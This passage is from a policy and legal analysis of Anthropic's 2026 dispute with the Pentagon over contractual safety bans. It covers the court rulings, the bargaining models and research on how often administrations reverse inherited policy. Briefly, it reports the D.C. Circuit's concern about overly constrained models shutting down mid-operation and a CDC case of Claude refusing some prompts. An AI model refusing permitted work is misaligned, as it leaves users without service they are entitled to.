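A lab that wants to keep today's limits in place would therefore do best to leave the phrase "applicable law" out of the clause that sets them. It could attach the current standards to the contract and have the Pentagon promise to use the system only within them, even if later law or policy allows more. The contract could also require both parties to sign any change, and state what the government owes for each breach. A new administration could still terminate the contract and buy another model, but if it kept this one and used it outside the limits, the lab could claim the agreed sum without having to prove the dollar value of the harm to its reputation.

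## What happened when Anthropic refused new terms

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has tested a safety condition more severely than any other dispute, but contract law has played almost no part in it. Neither of the company's two lawsuits claims damages for breach of contract. Anthropic sued because the government responded to its refusal of new terms with measures that threatened far more than the contract.

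### From the agreement to the deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the military used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other contractors' platforms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025, the Pentagon added a direct two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, one of its four "other transaction" (OT) awards to AI labs. Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons applied throughout. The court found no sign that the Pentagon had considered the company a supply chain risk before March 2026.

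Talks over new terms began in autumn 2025, and from December Amodei and Emil Michael traded draft language by email. On 24 February 2026 Amodei met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". Hegseth then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the bans. That 1950 law lets the president make companies put government orders first. This account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it.

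Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. They make more sense as bargaining, because either would have left Anthropic worse off for refusing.

### The orders of 27 February to 5 March

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though the Pentagon and some others would have six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no military contractor, supplier or partner could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. Read literally, this would have barred military contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to their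 military contracts.

Civilian agencies began complying within hours. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform that day, and the Treasury announced the following Monday that it was ending all use.

The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael completed a four-page memo on 2 March, Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days and write the ban into current and future contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the appeals court's chronology, dates the order to 6 March.

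Michael's memo contains the government's whole analysis of the risk. He wrote that a "potentially manageable" business negotiation had turned in stages into an unacceptable threat. Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law and, by his account, had asked for a role in approving operations. It had then used the talks for publicity, and its leaders had questioned a use of Claude during active operations. None of these steps involved tampering with a model. Amodei had also told the Pentagon, before any of the orders, that Anthropic did not object to the use in question.

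The Pentagon's rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who ran research and engineering, wrote it instead, while negotiating with Anthropic. He later explained that his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganisation. On 4 March, two days after completing the memo, he emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying that "I think we are very close here."

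### Banning Claude and still using it

The government also demanded that Anthropic keep supplying the products it was banning. Trump warned that if the company did not help during the phase-out, he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" against it, with civil and criminal consequences. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. During this period, the Washington Post reported on Claude's use in the Iran campaign and on officials' readiness to compel supply. In late August, Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, still described Anthropic tools as "currently in use" at the Pentagon.

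A phase-out is consistent with a sincere concern about risk, because removing software from a military at war is dangerous too. New deployments are harder to reconcile with that concern. According to news reports before Lin's court, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April. NASA did the same. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, described the administration as not fully aligned on the company by September.

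It is less clear whether Anthropic's own contracts ended. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled them after the designation. But government lawyers argued before Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended, and Lin said this was because of an injunction she had issued in March.

### Two supply chain laws

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and challenges under each go to a different court. Under the 2018 law, as Lawfare explained, an excluded company has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed there and in California on 9 March.

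| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 2011 | 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit |
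| Result | Judge Lin set the designation aside on 27 August | The court upheld the exclusion, 2 to 1, on 25 September |

Congress passed Section 3252 out of concern that a global technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The later law has looser wording, and the D.C. Circuit case depended largely on whether "manipulate" also implies bad intent.

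Section 3252 also poses a risk to suppliers because it restricts review in any federal court when the government limits disclosure of a determination. Lawfare argued that Anthropic had several ways around this restriction, and the government ultimately put its entire record on the public docket. But a future secretary who kept the reasons secret could force a lab to litigate whether a court can hear its case before it could challenge the designation.

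### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in Section 3252. Michael had written that terms stricter than the law gave the company an "operational veto" and so met the definition. Lin read the statute as covering covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Any supplier of military software could try to slip something harmful into an update, and in Lin's view Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and explained its refusal in public.

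The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. The secretary must decide that no milder measure is reasonably available and tell Congress which alternatives he considered. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees, and none discussed an alternative.

For its free speech claim under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions. Lin found direct evidence of this in what officials had said. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the terms without speaking publicly.

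Lin found that it had not. The military had accepted the two bans for two years while praising Claude, and the private talks had stayed cordial. The government also told her it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. She took this as a concession that accepting the new terms would not have saved the company. Yet on 24 February Hegseth had offered to spare Anthropic if it accepted them.

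The government has more latitude over speech when it manages its own contractors than when it regulates the public. Lin decided that the government could not claim this latitude, because a government-wide ban and a boycott by private firms went well beyond ending a contract. She would have reached the same result even if the government could claim it. She also ruled that the government owed Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before labeling it a security risk and excluding it from federal work. With notice, Anthropic could have corrected Michael's mistaken belief that the company could access a model after it was deployed.

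By then the government had changed its explanation. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from updates. A deployed Claude model does not change, but Anthropic trains each replacement, so every upgrade gives the company another chance to influence what the military can do. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it. The government had not shown that those tests would miss a planted flaw.

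Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. It won most of its other claims, including its challenge to Hegseth's order to contractors, which the government conceded had no statutory basis. But Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. Her ruling protects a lab's right to criticise the government and to receive fair procedure, but does not preserve the safety condition. A lab that refused quietly would probably have less evidence of retaliation and would rely more on arguing that refusing a term does not make it a saboteur.

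### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 8 April the appeals court declined to suspend the exclusion while it heard the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, ruled for the Pentagon.

The best public account of the court's reasoning is *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Anthropic had argued that Congress aimed the 2018 law at hostile states and other bad actors. The majority focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*" it does it. It took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Neither definition requires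 deceit or ill will.

The appeals court majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that the "continued integration of Claude" posed a supply chain risk. In Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas describes the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail. On this reading, a supplier can pose a supply chain risk even if it states a limit openly and enforces it for reasons most people would admire.

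That worry is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot shut down a deployed model, unless it refers to refusals trained in before deployment. In the record's one real example of unwanted refusals, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in 2025 that Claude rejected some of its prompts. The agency was using the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. For Claude Gov, Lin described the two bans as purely contractual limits that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce, which conflicts with Fortune's report of built-in safeguards.

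The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. According to Reuters, the judges in the majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably in designating Anthropic after the company refused to allow the two uses. The court therefore considered the refusal a sufficient reason to exclude Anthropic and did not treat the exclusion as punishment for the company's opinions.

The two courts' readings of the statutes can both be right, because "an adversary" who might "subvert" a system is a narrower category than "any person" who might "manipulate" one. Their First Amendment rulings are harder to reconcile, since both concern what the same officials did in the same week. They may differ partly because Lin judged the whole campaign together, including the president's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which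 looks much more like an ordinary purchasing decision.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Using the same rules of interpretation and the law's history, she concluded that Congress was targeting "nefarious actors" who commit subversive acts through deception. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation if it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

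Her warning applies especially to technical safeguards. OpenAI runs its own filters, which can control how its model operates and decline to allow a request. That fits the majority's definitions of "manipulate" and "deny" at least as well as Anthropic's contractual bans do. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's filters in 2026, but a later secretary who disliked them could cite this ruling. The secretary would still have to find that exclusion was necessary for national security and that milder measures were not reasonably available. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had met those requirements in Anthropic's case. Technical controls make a safety condition harder to evade, but they may also make it easier for the government to exclude the lab that uses them.

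### What refusal can cost

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the $200 million ceiling of its July 2025 agreement. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which is unrelated to defence.

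Anthropic made the estimate itself and assumed that every measure would stay in force. Lin blocked the broadest measures, first provisionally in March and then in her August judgment. The government argued that Anthropic's revenue growth in the spring showed the company had suffered little. Lin gave this argument little weight because the growth came after her injunction.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling still affects business outside the Pentagon. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Even if the law would let a contractor use Claude for other work, stopping entirely may be simpler than proving that no Claude-written code has reached a military system.

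To see how such losses change a bargain, suppose the lab in the worked example values its safety condition at 130, more than the 100 it earns from the contract. If the government drops the condition after the lab has spent its 40, the lab gets 100 − 130 = −30 by staying and 0 by leaving. The government keeps its promise because the lab would otherwise leave.

Now suppose that leaving also brings a designation that costs the lab 60.

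| Lab's choice after the government drops the condition | Without a designation | With a designation |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | −30 | −30 |
| Leave | 0 | −60 |

The lab now does better by staying, so the government can break its promise and gain 30. Only a lab that values the condition at more than 160 would still leave. Anthropic behaved like such a lab, although it may also have doubted the threat or expected a court to lift the penalty.

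This power makes it harder for the government to get its next contract. Without the threat of designation, the lab in this example would sign even if there were up to a 60 per cent chance that later officials would drop its condition, because it could then walk away and lose only its 40. If the lab might be designated, that limit falls to about 46 per cent. Some labs that would have signed will refuse, and others will ask for more money. Labs that care little about safety conditions have no reason to change their terms, so the threat also makes the military more likely to choose them as suppliers.

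### Is this only a buyer choosing a supplier?

A less alarming reading of the D.C. Circuit's decision is that the court let the Pentagon do for its own systems what any buyer may do, which is drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agreed that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer, a fellow at the conservative America First Policy Institute, had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon.

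The Pentagon had a practical reason to do more than cancel its own agreement. It got much of its access to Claude through other companies, so it could have stopped buying directly from Anthropic and still received Claude inside a contractor's product. The government made this argument to Lin. She replied that Michael had never mentioned it in his memo, and that ordinary procurement rules already limit subcontracts with excluded companies, except those for off-the-shelf products.

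Anthropic relied on the Pentagon's freedom to walk away as a buyer, telling the appeals court that the law required the Pentagon to consider this milder step before blacklisting it. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer answered that the Pentagon had to act quickly and faced a "very real prospect of new red lines". However, the phase-out gave the Pentagon six months.

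The narrower reading explains the loss of the contract and, less convincingly, a ban on Claude inside contractors' military products. It does not explain a public finding that an American company endangers national security, or the orders covering civilian agencies and unrelated commerce. Lin struck down most of those orders. If her judgment stands, a lab that refuses new terms risks losing its military business and being labeled a danger to national security, but the Pentagon cannot order its contractors to boycott the company altogether.

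### The appeals

The government appealed Lin's March injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility. Anthropic also cites the conflict with Lin's ruling and argues that Hegseth denied it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

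In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in November, and no settlement had become public by early December. Until the full court acts, the Pentagon may treat a lab's insistence on a safety condition as a supply chain risk under the 2018 law, whatever the lab's motives.

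## How often new administrations undo inherited policy

The Anthropic dispute is a single case, and the same president and defense secretary were in office throughout. Too few AI agreements are public to calculate how often a new administration drops a safety condition. But political scientists have counted how often American governments undo executive orders, agencies, laws and regulations, and the World Bank economist J. Luis Guasch made a similar count for infrastructure contracts in Latin America.

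Many of these researchers use survival analysis, which epidemiologists use to study how long patients live with an illness. It estimates a hazard, the chance that something ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. The hazard can change with events, such as the arrival of a president from the other party. The method also includes cases that were still going when the study ended, which a simple average of lifespans would have to leave out.

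### Executive orders

New presidents usually cancel some of their predecessors' executive orders quickly. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, and Obama revoked nine of Bush's. On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda in one document, including the 2023 order on AI. Most orders, however, are not revoked. Lowande and Poznansky's *Executive Action that Lasts* counts about 1,600 revocations among roughly 6,500 orders issued since 1937, or one in four.

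Even that share exaggerates how often presidents reverse each other. In 1986 Reagan cancelled more than 360 orders at once, and the White House described them as obsolete or inactive. Without them the share falls to about 19 per cent.

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, examined why some executive orders last longer than others. She expected an order to be at greater risk of being revoked under a president who disagreed with the one who signed it. She also expected orders to last longer if the presidents who signed them had faced a Congress controlled by the other party, because such presidents have reason to moderate what they sign. Her survival analysis of revocations from 1937 to 2013 supported the theory.

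Lowande and Poznansky later found errors in her data, including 65 orders matched to the wrong revoking president. Correcting the errors changed the results little, but adding or removing control variables could make the main political effects positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero. The effect of disagreement between presidents was the most robust.

A simpler test was whether a president revoked an order in the first full term after the one in which it was signed. That happened to about 11 per cent of orders. The chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher when the next president came from the opposing party, but even those presidents left most orders in place.

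An order's content also affects how likely it is to be revoked. Lowande and Poznansky separated orders that move, release or assign government property or people from those that mainly set rules for the future. A new president can't make a declassified document secret again, or easily reclaim land that the government has sold. Presidents revoked 21 per cent of the orders with lasting effects and 30 per cent of the others. An order telling agencies not to use AI in a certain way would probably belong to the group revoked more often, since it works only while officials keep obeying it. An order to publish safety test results would be harder to reverse once the results were out.

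A president may also protect an order by strengthening the people who will later defend it. *Persistent unilateral action* presents a formal model in which a sympathetic president's action helps a weak interest group and so softens later opposition. If an order required outside safety audits, for example, auditing firms would have a reason to fight its repeal.

### Agencies

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) lists 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 251, or 59 per cent, were gone by the end of 1997. Lewis gives the share as 62 per cent, but The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* uses the correct figure. Scholars had long believed that government agencies almost never disappear, and Herbert Kaufman reported in 1976 that only 27 of 421 had done so. His sample left out agencies that Congress or the president had created after 1923 and ended before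 1973. Lewis avoided this bias by including agencies whether or not they had survived.

Political turnover was one of the main causes. An agency's hazard was about 67 per cent higher when the president came from a different party than the president who was in office when it was created. It was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress as when control was divided. The hazard was highest when one party had created the agency while in full control and the other party later gained full control. Lewis puts that increase at 236 per cent, which he calculated by adding the separate effects. But effects multiply in this kind of model, so his coefficients imply a hazard about five times as high as under divided government with a president from the party that held the presidency at the agency's creation.

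Lewis found that agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. This supports the case for putting safety conditions into law, though the protection is weaker than if the House, the Senate and the president decided independently, which would make statutory agencies only a quarter as likely to end. Some of the difference may also come from selection, because Congress is more likely to legislate for an agency that already has broad support.

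The 59 per cent figure includes many reorganisations. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions all changed, even when its staff kept doing some of the same work. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, for instance, it gave the remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board. A change of name alone did not count, so neither renaming of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre since June 2025 would count by itself. Lewis also left out research institutions, advisory bodies and offices too small to appear in the government's manual.

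### Laws and spending programmes

Congress rarely repeals an important law outright. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, found 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about 1.3 per two-year Congress. The government publishes no list of repeals, so they compiled one from old newspapers and reference books. Their list may omit repeals that attracted little notice.

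*Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (Ragusa and Birkhead, 2015) describes a survival model that points to party strength as the main cause of repeal. Repeal is most likely when a united majority takes power after a long time in opposition, as Republicans did in 1995. The model predicts that a one-standard-deviation rise in their unity would have increased the probability of repeal by 208 per cent. For a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade, greater unity made no difference.

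Ragusa, in *Undoing Past Policies*, explains why repealing a law is harder than passing one. Lawmakers writing a new law can adjust its terms and trade favours until they have a majority. When they consider a repeal, they can only keep the law or return to the previous policy. By then the companies and voters who benefit from the law have organised to defend it. Ragusa also found little evidence that lawmakers repeal laws because the laws have stopped working, which suggests that turnover accounts for more repeals than new information does.

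For landmark laws since the 1950s, the risk of repeal climbs for about ten years after passage, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Handicapping GOP prospects of repealing Obamacare in the 114th Congress*. Ragusa adds that the risk then drops sharply as the law becomes entrenched. If an AI safety law followed this pattern, it would be at greatest risk after two or three presidential elections, when its original sponsors might have left office.

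Congress can also change a law without repealing it. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied how soon Congress amends significant laws. They found that laws passed by strong, unified coalitions went longer before being amended than laws passed by diverse ones. This counts against the hope that bipartisan compromise will make an AI law durable. But an amendment can strengthen a law as well as weaken it, so early amendment does not always mean that the law's protections have been lost.

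Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, tracked the spending and legal status of federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003. Later Congresses were more likely to end a programme or cut its spending if the party that controlled Congress when the programme was created had since lost seats. Spending data can show cutbacks that a list of repeals would miss. Because the sample contains only domestic programmes, it is a better guide to civilian AI testing than to military contracts.

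### Regulations and the Congressional Review Act

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress undo a regulation without the slow process an agency must follow to repeal one itself. Agencies must send their new rules to Congress, which has roughly 60 days on its own calendar to start overturning them by joint resolution. Senators cannot filibuster the resolution, so a simple majority is enough, though the president must still sign it. The agency then may not reissue the rule in "substantially the same" form unless Congress passes a law allowing it. For rules finished in the last months of an outgoing administration, the 60-day period restarts when the new Congress meets.

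Congress used this procedure to overturn one rule in 2001, 15 in 2017, one in 2018 and three in 2021. GAO counts 42 overturned rules since 1996, which leaves 22 since January 2025. Each group of repeals came after one party had won the presidency from the other and also controlled both chambers. At other times, a president can veto any resolution against the administration's own rules. Federal agencies issue around 3,000 rules a year, so 42 is a tiny share of the total, but most rules are routine and nobody wants to overturn them.

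Congress has also stretched the act to cover more than recent, formal rules. In 2018 it overturned guidance on car loans from 2013, which was still open to review because the agency had never submitted it to Congress. In 2025 it cancelled federal waivers that let California set its own vehicle emissions standards, although GAO had concluded that the act did not apply to them. Congress could overturn general guidance on AI safety in the same way. A condition in one company's contract should be safe, because the act excludes rules that apply only to particular parties.

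Bethany Davis Noll and Richard Revesz (2019), in *Regulation in Transition*, describe two other tools that the first Trump administration used heavily alongside the act. When someone has already sued over an inherited rule, the new administration can ask the court to pause the case while the agency reconsiders the rule. If a court has already suspended the rule, the pause keeps it out of force without a ruling on whether it was lawful. For example, the Supreme Court suspended Obama's main climate rule for power plants in 2016, the appeals court paused the case in 2017, and the rule never took effect. An agency can also postpone a rule's deadlines, sometimes without the comment period that a repeal would require.

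Courts stopped many of the first-term rollbacks. The Institute for Policy Integrity, a think tank at New York University, tracked about 250 legal challenges to the administration's agency actions and found that the government lost roughly four-fifths of them. Earlier administrations had usually won around 70 per cent of comparable cases. The institute counted a case as a loss if the agency withdrew its policy after being sued. It left out policies that nobody challenged, so the figure does not mean that four-fifths of all rollbacks failed. An agency that lost because it had skipped a required step could often try again.

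The best-known loss involved a 2012 Obama administration memo that protected from deportation many immigrants who had arrived as children. Trump's officials tried to end the programme in 2017, but the Supreme Court set their decision aside in 2020, partly because they had not properly considered how people had come to rely on the programme. So even a policy created by memo rather than regulation can be hard to withdraw if many people have planned their lives around it. A lab that had invested in reliance on a general AI policy could make a similar argument, although the government might only need to explain its decision better on a second attempt.

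This record may overstate the protection courts now give. In June 2025 the Supreme Court sharply limited district judges' power to block policies nationwide by injunction. Its two emergency orders on grants that year narrowed their authority further.

### Infrastructure contracts

Contracts are closer to the AI agreements than any of these instruments are. In *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (2004), Guasch examined more than 1,000 concessions that Latin American and Caribbean governments awarded between the mid-1980s and 2000. Under a concession, a company builds or runs infrastructure such as a toll road or water system for a fixed period, usually in return for user fees. The parties renegotiated about 30 per cent of the contracts. The rate was about 55 per cent in transport and 74 per cent in water and sanitation, and much lower in telecommunications. Renegotiation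 came an average of 2.2 years after the award, though many concessions were meant to run for decades.

Companies started about 61 per cent of the renegotiations, and both sides sought some of the others. Governments acting alone started 26 per cent, which works out to about 8 per cent of all concessions. Many companies had won their concessions by offering very low prices, then asked for better terms once the government depended on them. This is the same time inconsistency problem as in the worked example, with the supplier breaking the promise. The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its bans corresponds to the renegotiations that governments started.

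Guasch also compared renegotiation rates for contracts with different features. The parties renegotiated about 17 per cent of concessions awarded when a regulator already existed, compared with 61 per cent of those awarded when there was none. The rate was about 17 per cent when the regulatory framework was in a law, 28 per cent when it was in a decree and 40 per cent when it was only in the contract. The parties renegotiated 60 per cent of contracts that governments awarded for the lowest price to users, compared with 11 per cent of those awarded for the highest payment to the state.

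These are simple comparisons, and countries with working regulators may differ in other ways, such as having stronger courts. Guasch, Laffont and Straub (2008) partly addressed this problem in a statistical study of water and transport concessions in five countries, and still found that a regulator reduced the chance of renegotiation at a company's request. This matters for AI contracts because no independent body currently decides whether the Pentagon or a lab has kept to a safety condition. However, a regulator that protects a government from an opportunistic company might not restrain the government itself.

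### Which results can be compared

The researchers counted different events over different periods, so their percentages do not form a ranking.

| Instrument | Event counted | Result | Obstacle to comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive orders | Formal revocation | About 25% ever; 11% in the next full presidential term | Includes mass removal of orders that no longer did anything |
| Agencies | Termination, or a change of name, location and functions | 59% between 1946 and 1997 | Much of the work continued elsewhere |
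| Major laws | Repeal | 89 from 1877 to 2012 | No count of all the laws that Congress could have repealed |
| Regulations | Disapproval under the Congressional Review Act | 42 since 1996 | Omits rules that agencies repealed or suspended themselves |
| Concessions | Renegotiation | 30%, after 2.2 years on average | The contract continued, and the company often wanted the change |

Lewis recorded 251 agency terminations over 6,477 years of agency life, or about 3.9 per cent a year. At a constant rate, about 15 per cent of agencies would end in a four-year term. As a rough comparison, presidents revoked 11 per cent of executive orders in the next term. The rate for agencies is slightly higher even though abolishing one often takes an act of Congress, while a president can revoke an order with a signature. The ease of undoing a policy is therefore a poor guide to how often governments undo it.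 Presidents have little reason to revoke an order that costs nothing and nobody notices, whereas an agency costs money every year.

Comparisons within a single study are more reliable, because the researcher counted the same event throughout. Lewis found that agencies created by statute lasted longer than those created by executive action, and Guasch found that rules in a law were more stable than rules in a decree or a contract. They studied different continents and instruments, so their agreement somewhat supports the view that statutory safety conditions would last longer than contractual ones.

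### Survival on paper

The sources in the table record formal events, but a policy can lose most of its effect without one. Ragusa notes that Congress can in practice repeal a law by amending it, cutting its funding or failing to renew it. Two recent examples would not appear in a list of repeals. In 2017 Republicans failed to repeal Obama's health insurance law but reduced its penalty for going uninsured to zero. In 2025 Congress left the Inflation Reduction Act, Biden's main climate law, in place but ended its tax credits for electric cars and cut short those for wind and solar power.

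Staff cuts can also weaken an agency without abolishing it. In March 2025 the Education Department announced that it would shrink to about half its former size. Only Congress can abolish the department, so it would still count as surviving under Lewis's definition. Similarly, an AI testing centre might keep its name and legal status after losing the engineers who can run the tests, or the Pentagon might keep a ban on some use of AI while dropping the checks that would reveal a breach.

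Formal records can also overstate a reversal. In 2015 Obama ordered local police forces to return certain military equipment, including tracked armoured vehicles and grenade launchers. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the Pentagon had already scrapped most of the returned equipment, and Lowande and Poznansky found that the revocation had no practical effect on the distribution of military surplus. Obama likewise ordered officials in 2009 to close the Guantánamo Bay prison within a year, but never managed to close it. Lowande and Poznansky attribute both failures partly to what the previous president had already done.

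For a safety condition, better measures would include how many models the government tested, how many people did the testing, how often a lab or an inspector checked for forbidden uses, and what happened after a breach. Outsiders can find some of this in a civilian agency's budgets and staff numbers, but most of it is secret for a model on a classified network.

### Why AI agreements may not follow the averages

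These averages include thousands of orders and contracts that no later official cared about. A limit on what the military may do with its most capable software is much more likely to attract a new administration's attention, especially if the two parties disagree about it. A lab that used the averages as its forecast could therefore underestimate the risk of losing its condition. It would sign readily, because in the worked example it expects to gain about 51 if that risk is 11 per cent and 36 if it is 30 per cent.

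The studies are also better at measuring reversals by a new administration than reversals by the same one. Lowande and Poznansky's main test covers only the next presidential term, and Lewis measures how far the parties in power have changed since an agency's creation. The Pentagon asked Anthropic for new terms within months of signing their agreement, under the same president. Guasch's data do include such early changes, but his operators had built roads and pipes they could not take away. A lab whose model has other customers can leave more easily, unless the government threatens it with something like a supply chain risk designation.

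Conditions have changed since the researchers collected much of their data. Lewis's sample ends in 1997, Guasch's in 2000 and Ragusa and Birkhead's in 2012. American parties have grown more united since the middle of the twentieth century, and Ragusa and Birkhead found repeal more likely when a united party had just returned to power. Presidential orders with lasting effects on property or people, which successors find hard to undo, were a majority until the early 1950s but have made up about one in five since the Reagan years.

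The short terms of AI agreements also make it harder to count lost safety conditions. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was to last two years, less than the average time that concessions ran before renegotiation. If such an agreement expires and the government signs the next one without the safety condition, none of these methods would count the loss, because the government has not revoked, repealed or renegotiated anything.

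## What became of the testing agreements between governments and AI labs

Since 2023 the US government has used voluntary pledges, a reporting order, testing agreements and a classified review to learn what new AI models can do. Only the reporting order was binding on the labs, and it is the only one that a president has revoked. The others formally remain in place, but how much they still do in practice depends on what testers can examine, what they publish and who runs the work.

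### The 2023 pledges and Biden's order

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would test new models before release, partly with outside experts. They also promised to guard the models' weights and report publicly on what the models could and could not do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The promises covered only models more powerful than those already on the market. The companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. No such federal regulations exist, so the pledges still apply on their own terms.

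Under the pledges, nobody was responsible for checking compliance. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 signatories on their public conduct in 2025 and found an average of 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero for securing their model weights. The scores cover only what companies disclosed, so some may have done more in private.

President Biden went further with Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, which relied on the Defense Production Act, the law that Hegseth later threatened to use against Anthropic. The order required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs, their security and the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make these reports routine, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office. The requirement still depended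 on the executive order, so Trump could end it by revoking the order, which he did on his first day back in office.

The Trump administration later wrote in the *2025 AI Action Plan* that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The revocation was a clear case of turnover, since the Republican platform had promised it before the election and no new discovery about AI prompted it.

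### The testing agreements

Revoking the order did not end the government's testing of models. The Commerce Department had created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at Biden's direction (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). It placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that mostly writes technical standards. In August 2024 the institute signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). Neither memorandum was legally binding, so neither depended on the executive order for its force.

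The agreements mainly gave the institute access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier labs. The institute still published some results with its British counterpart, reporting on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 that December.

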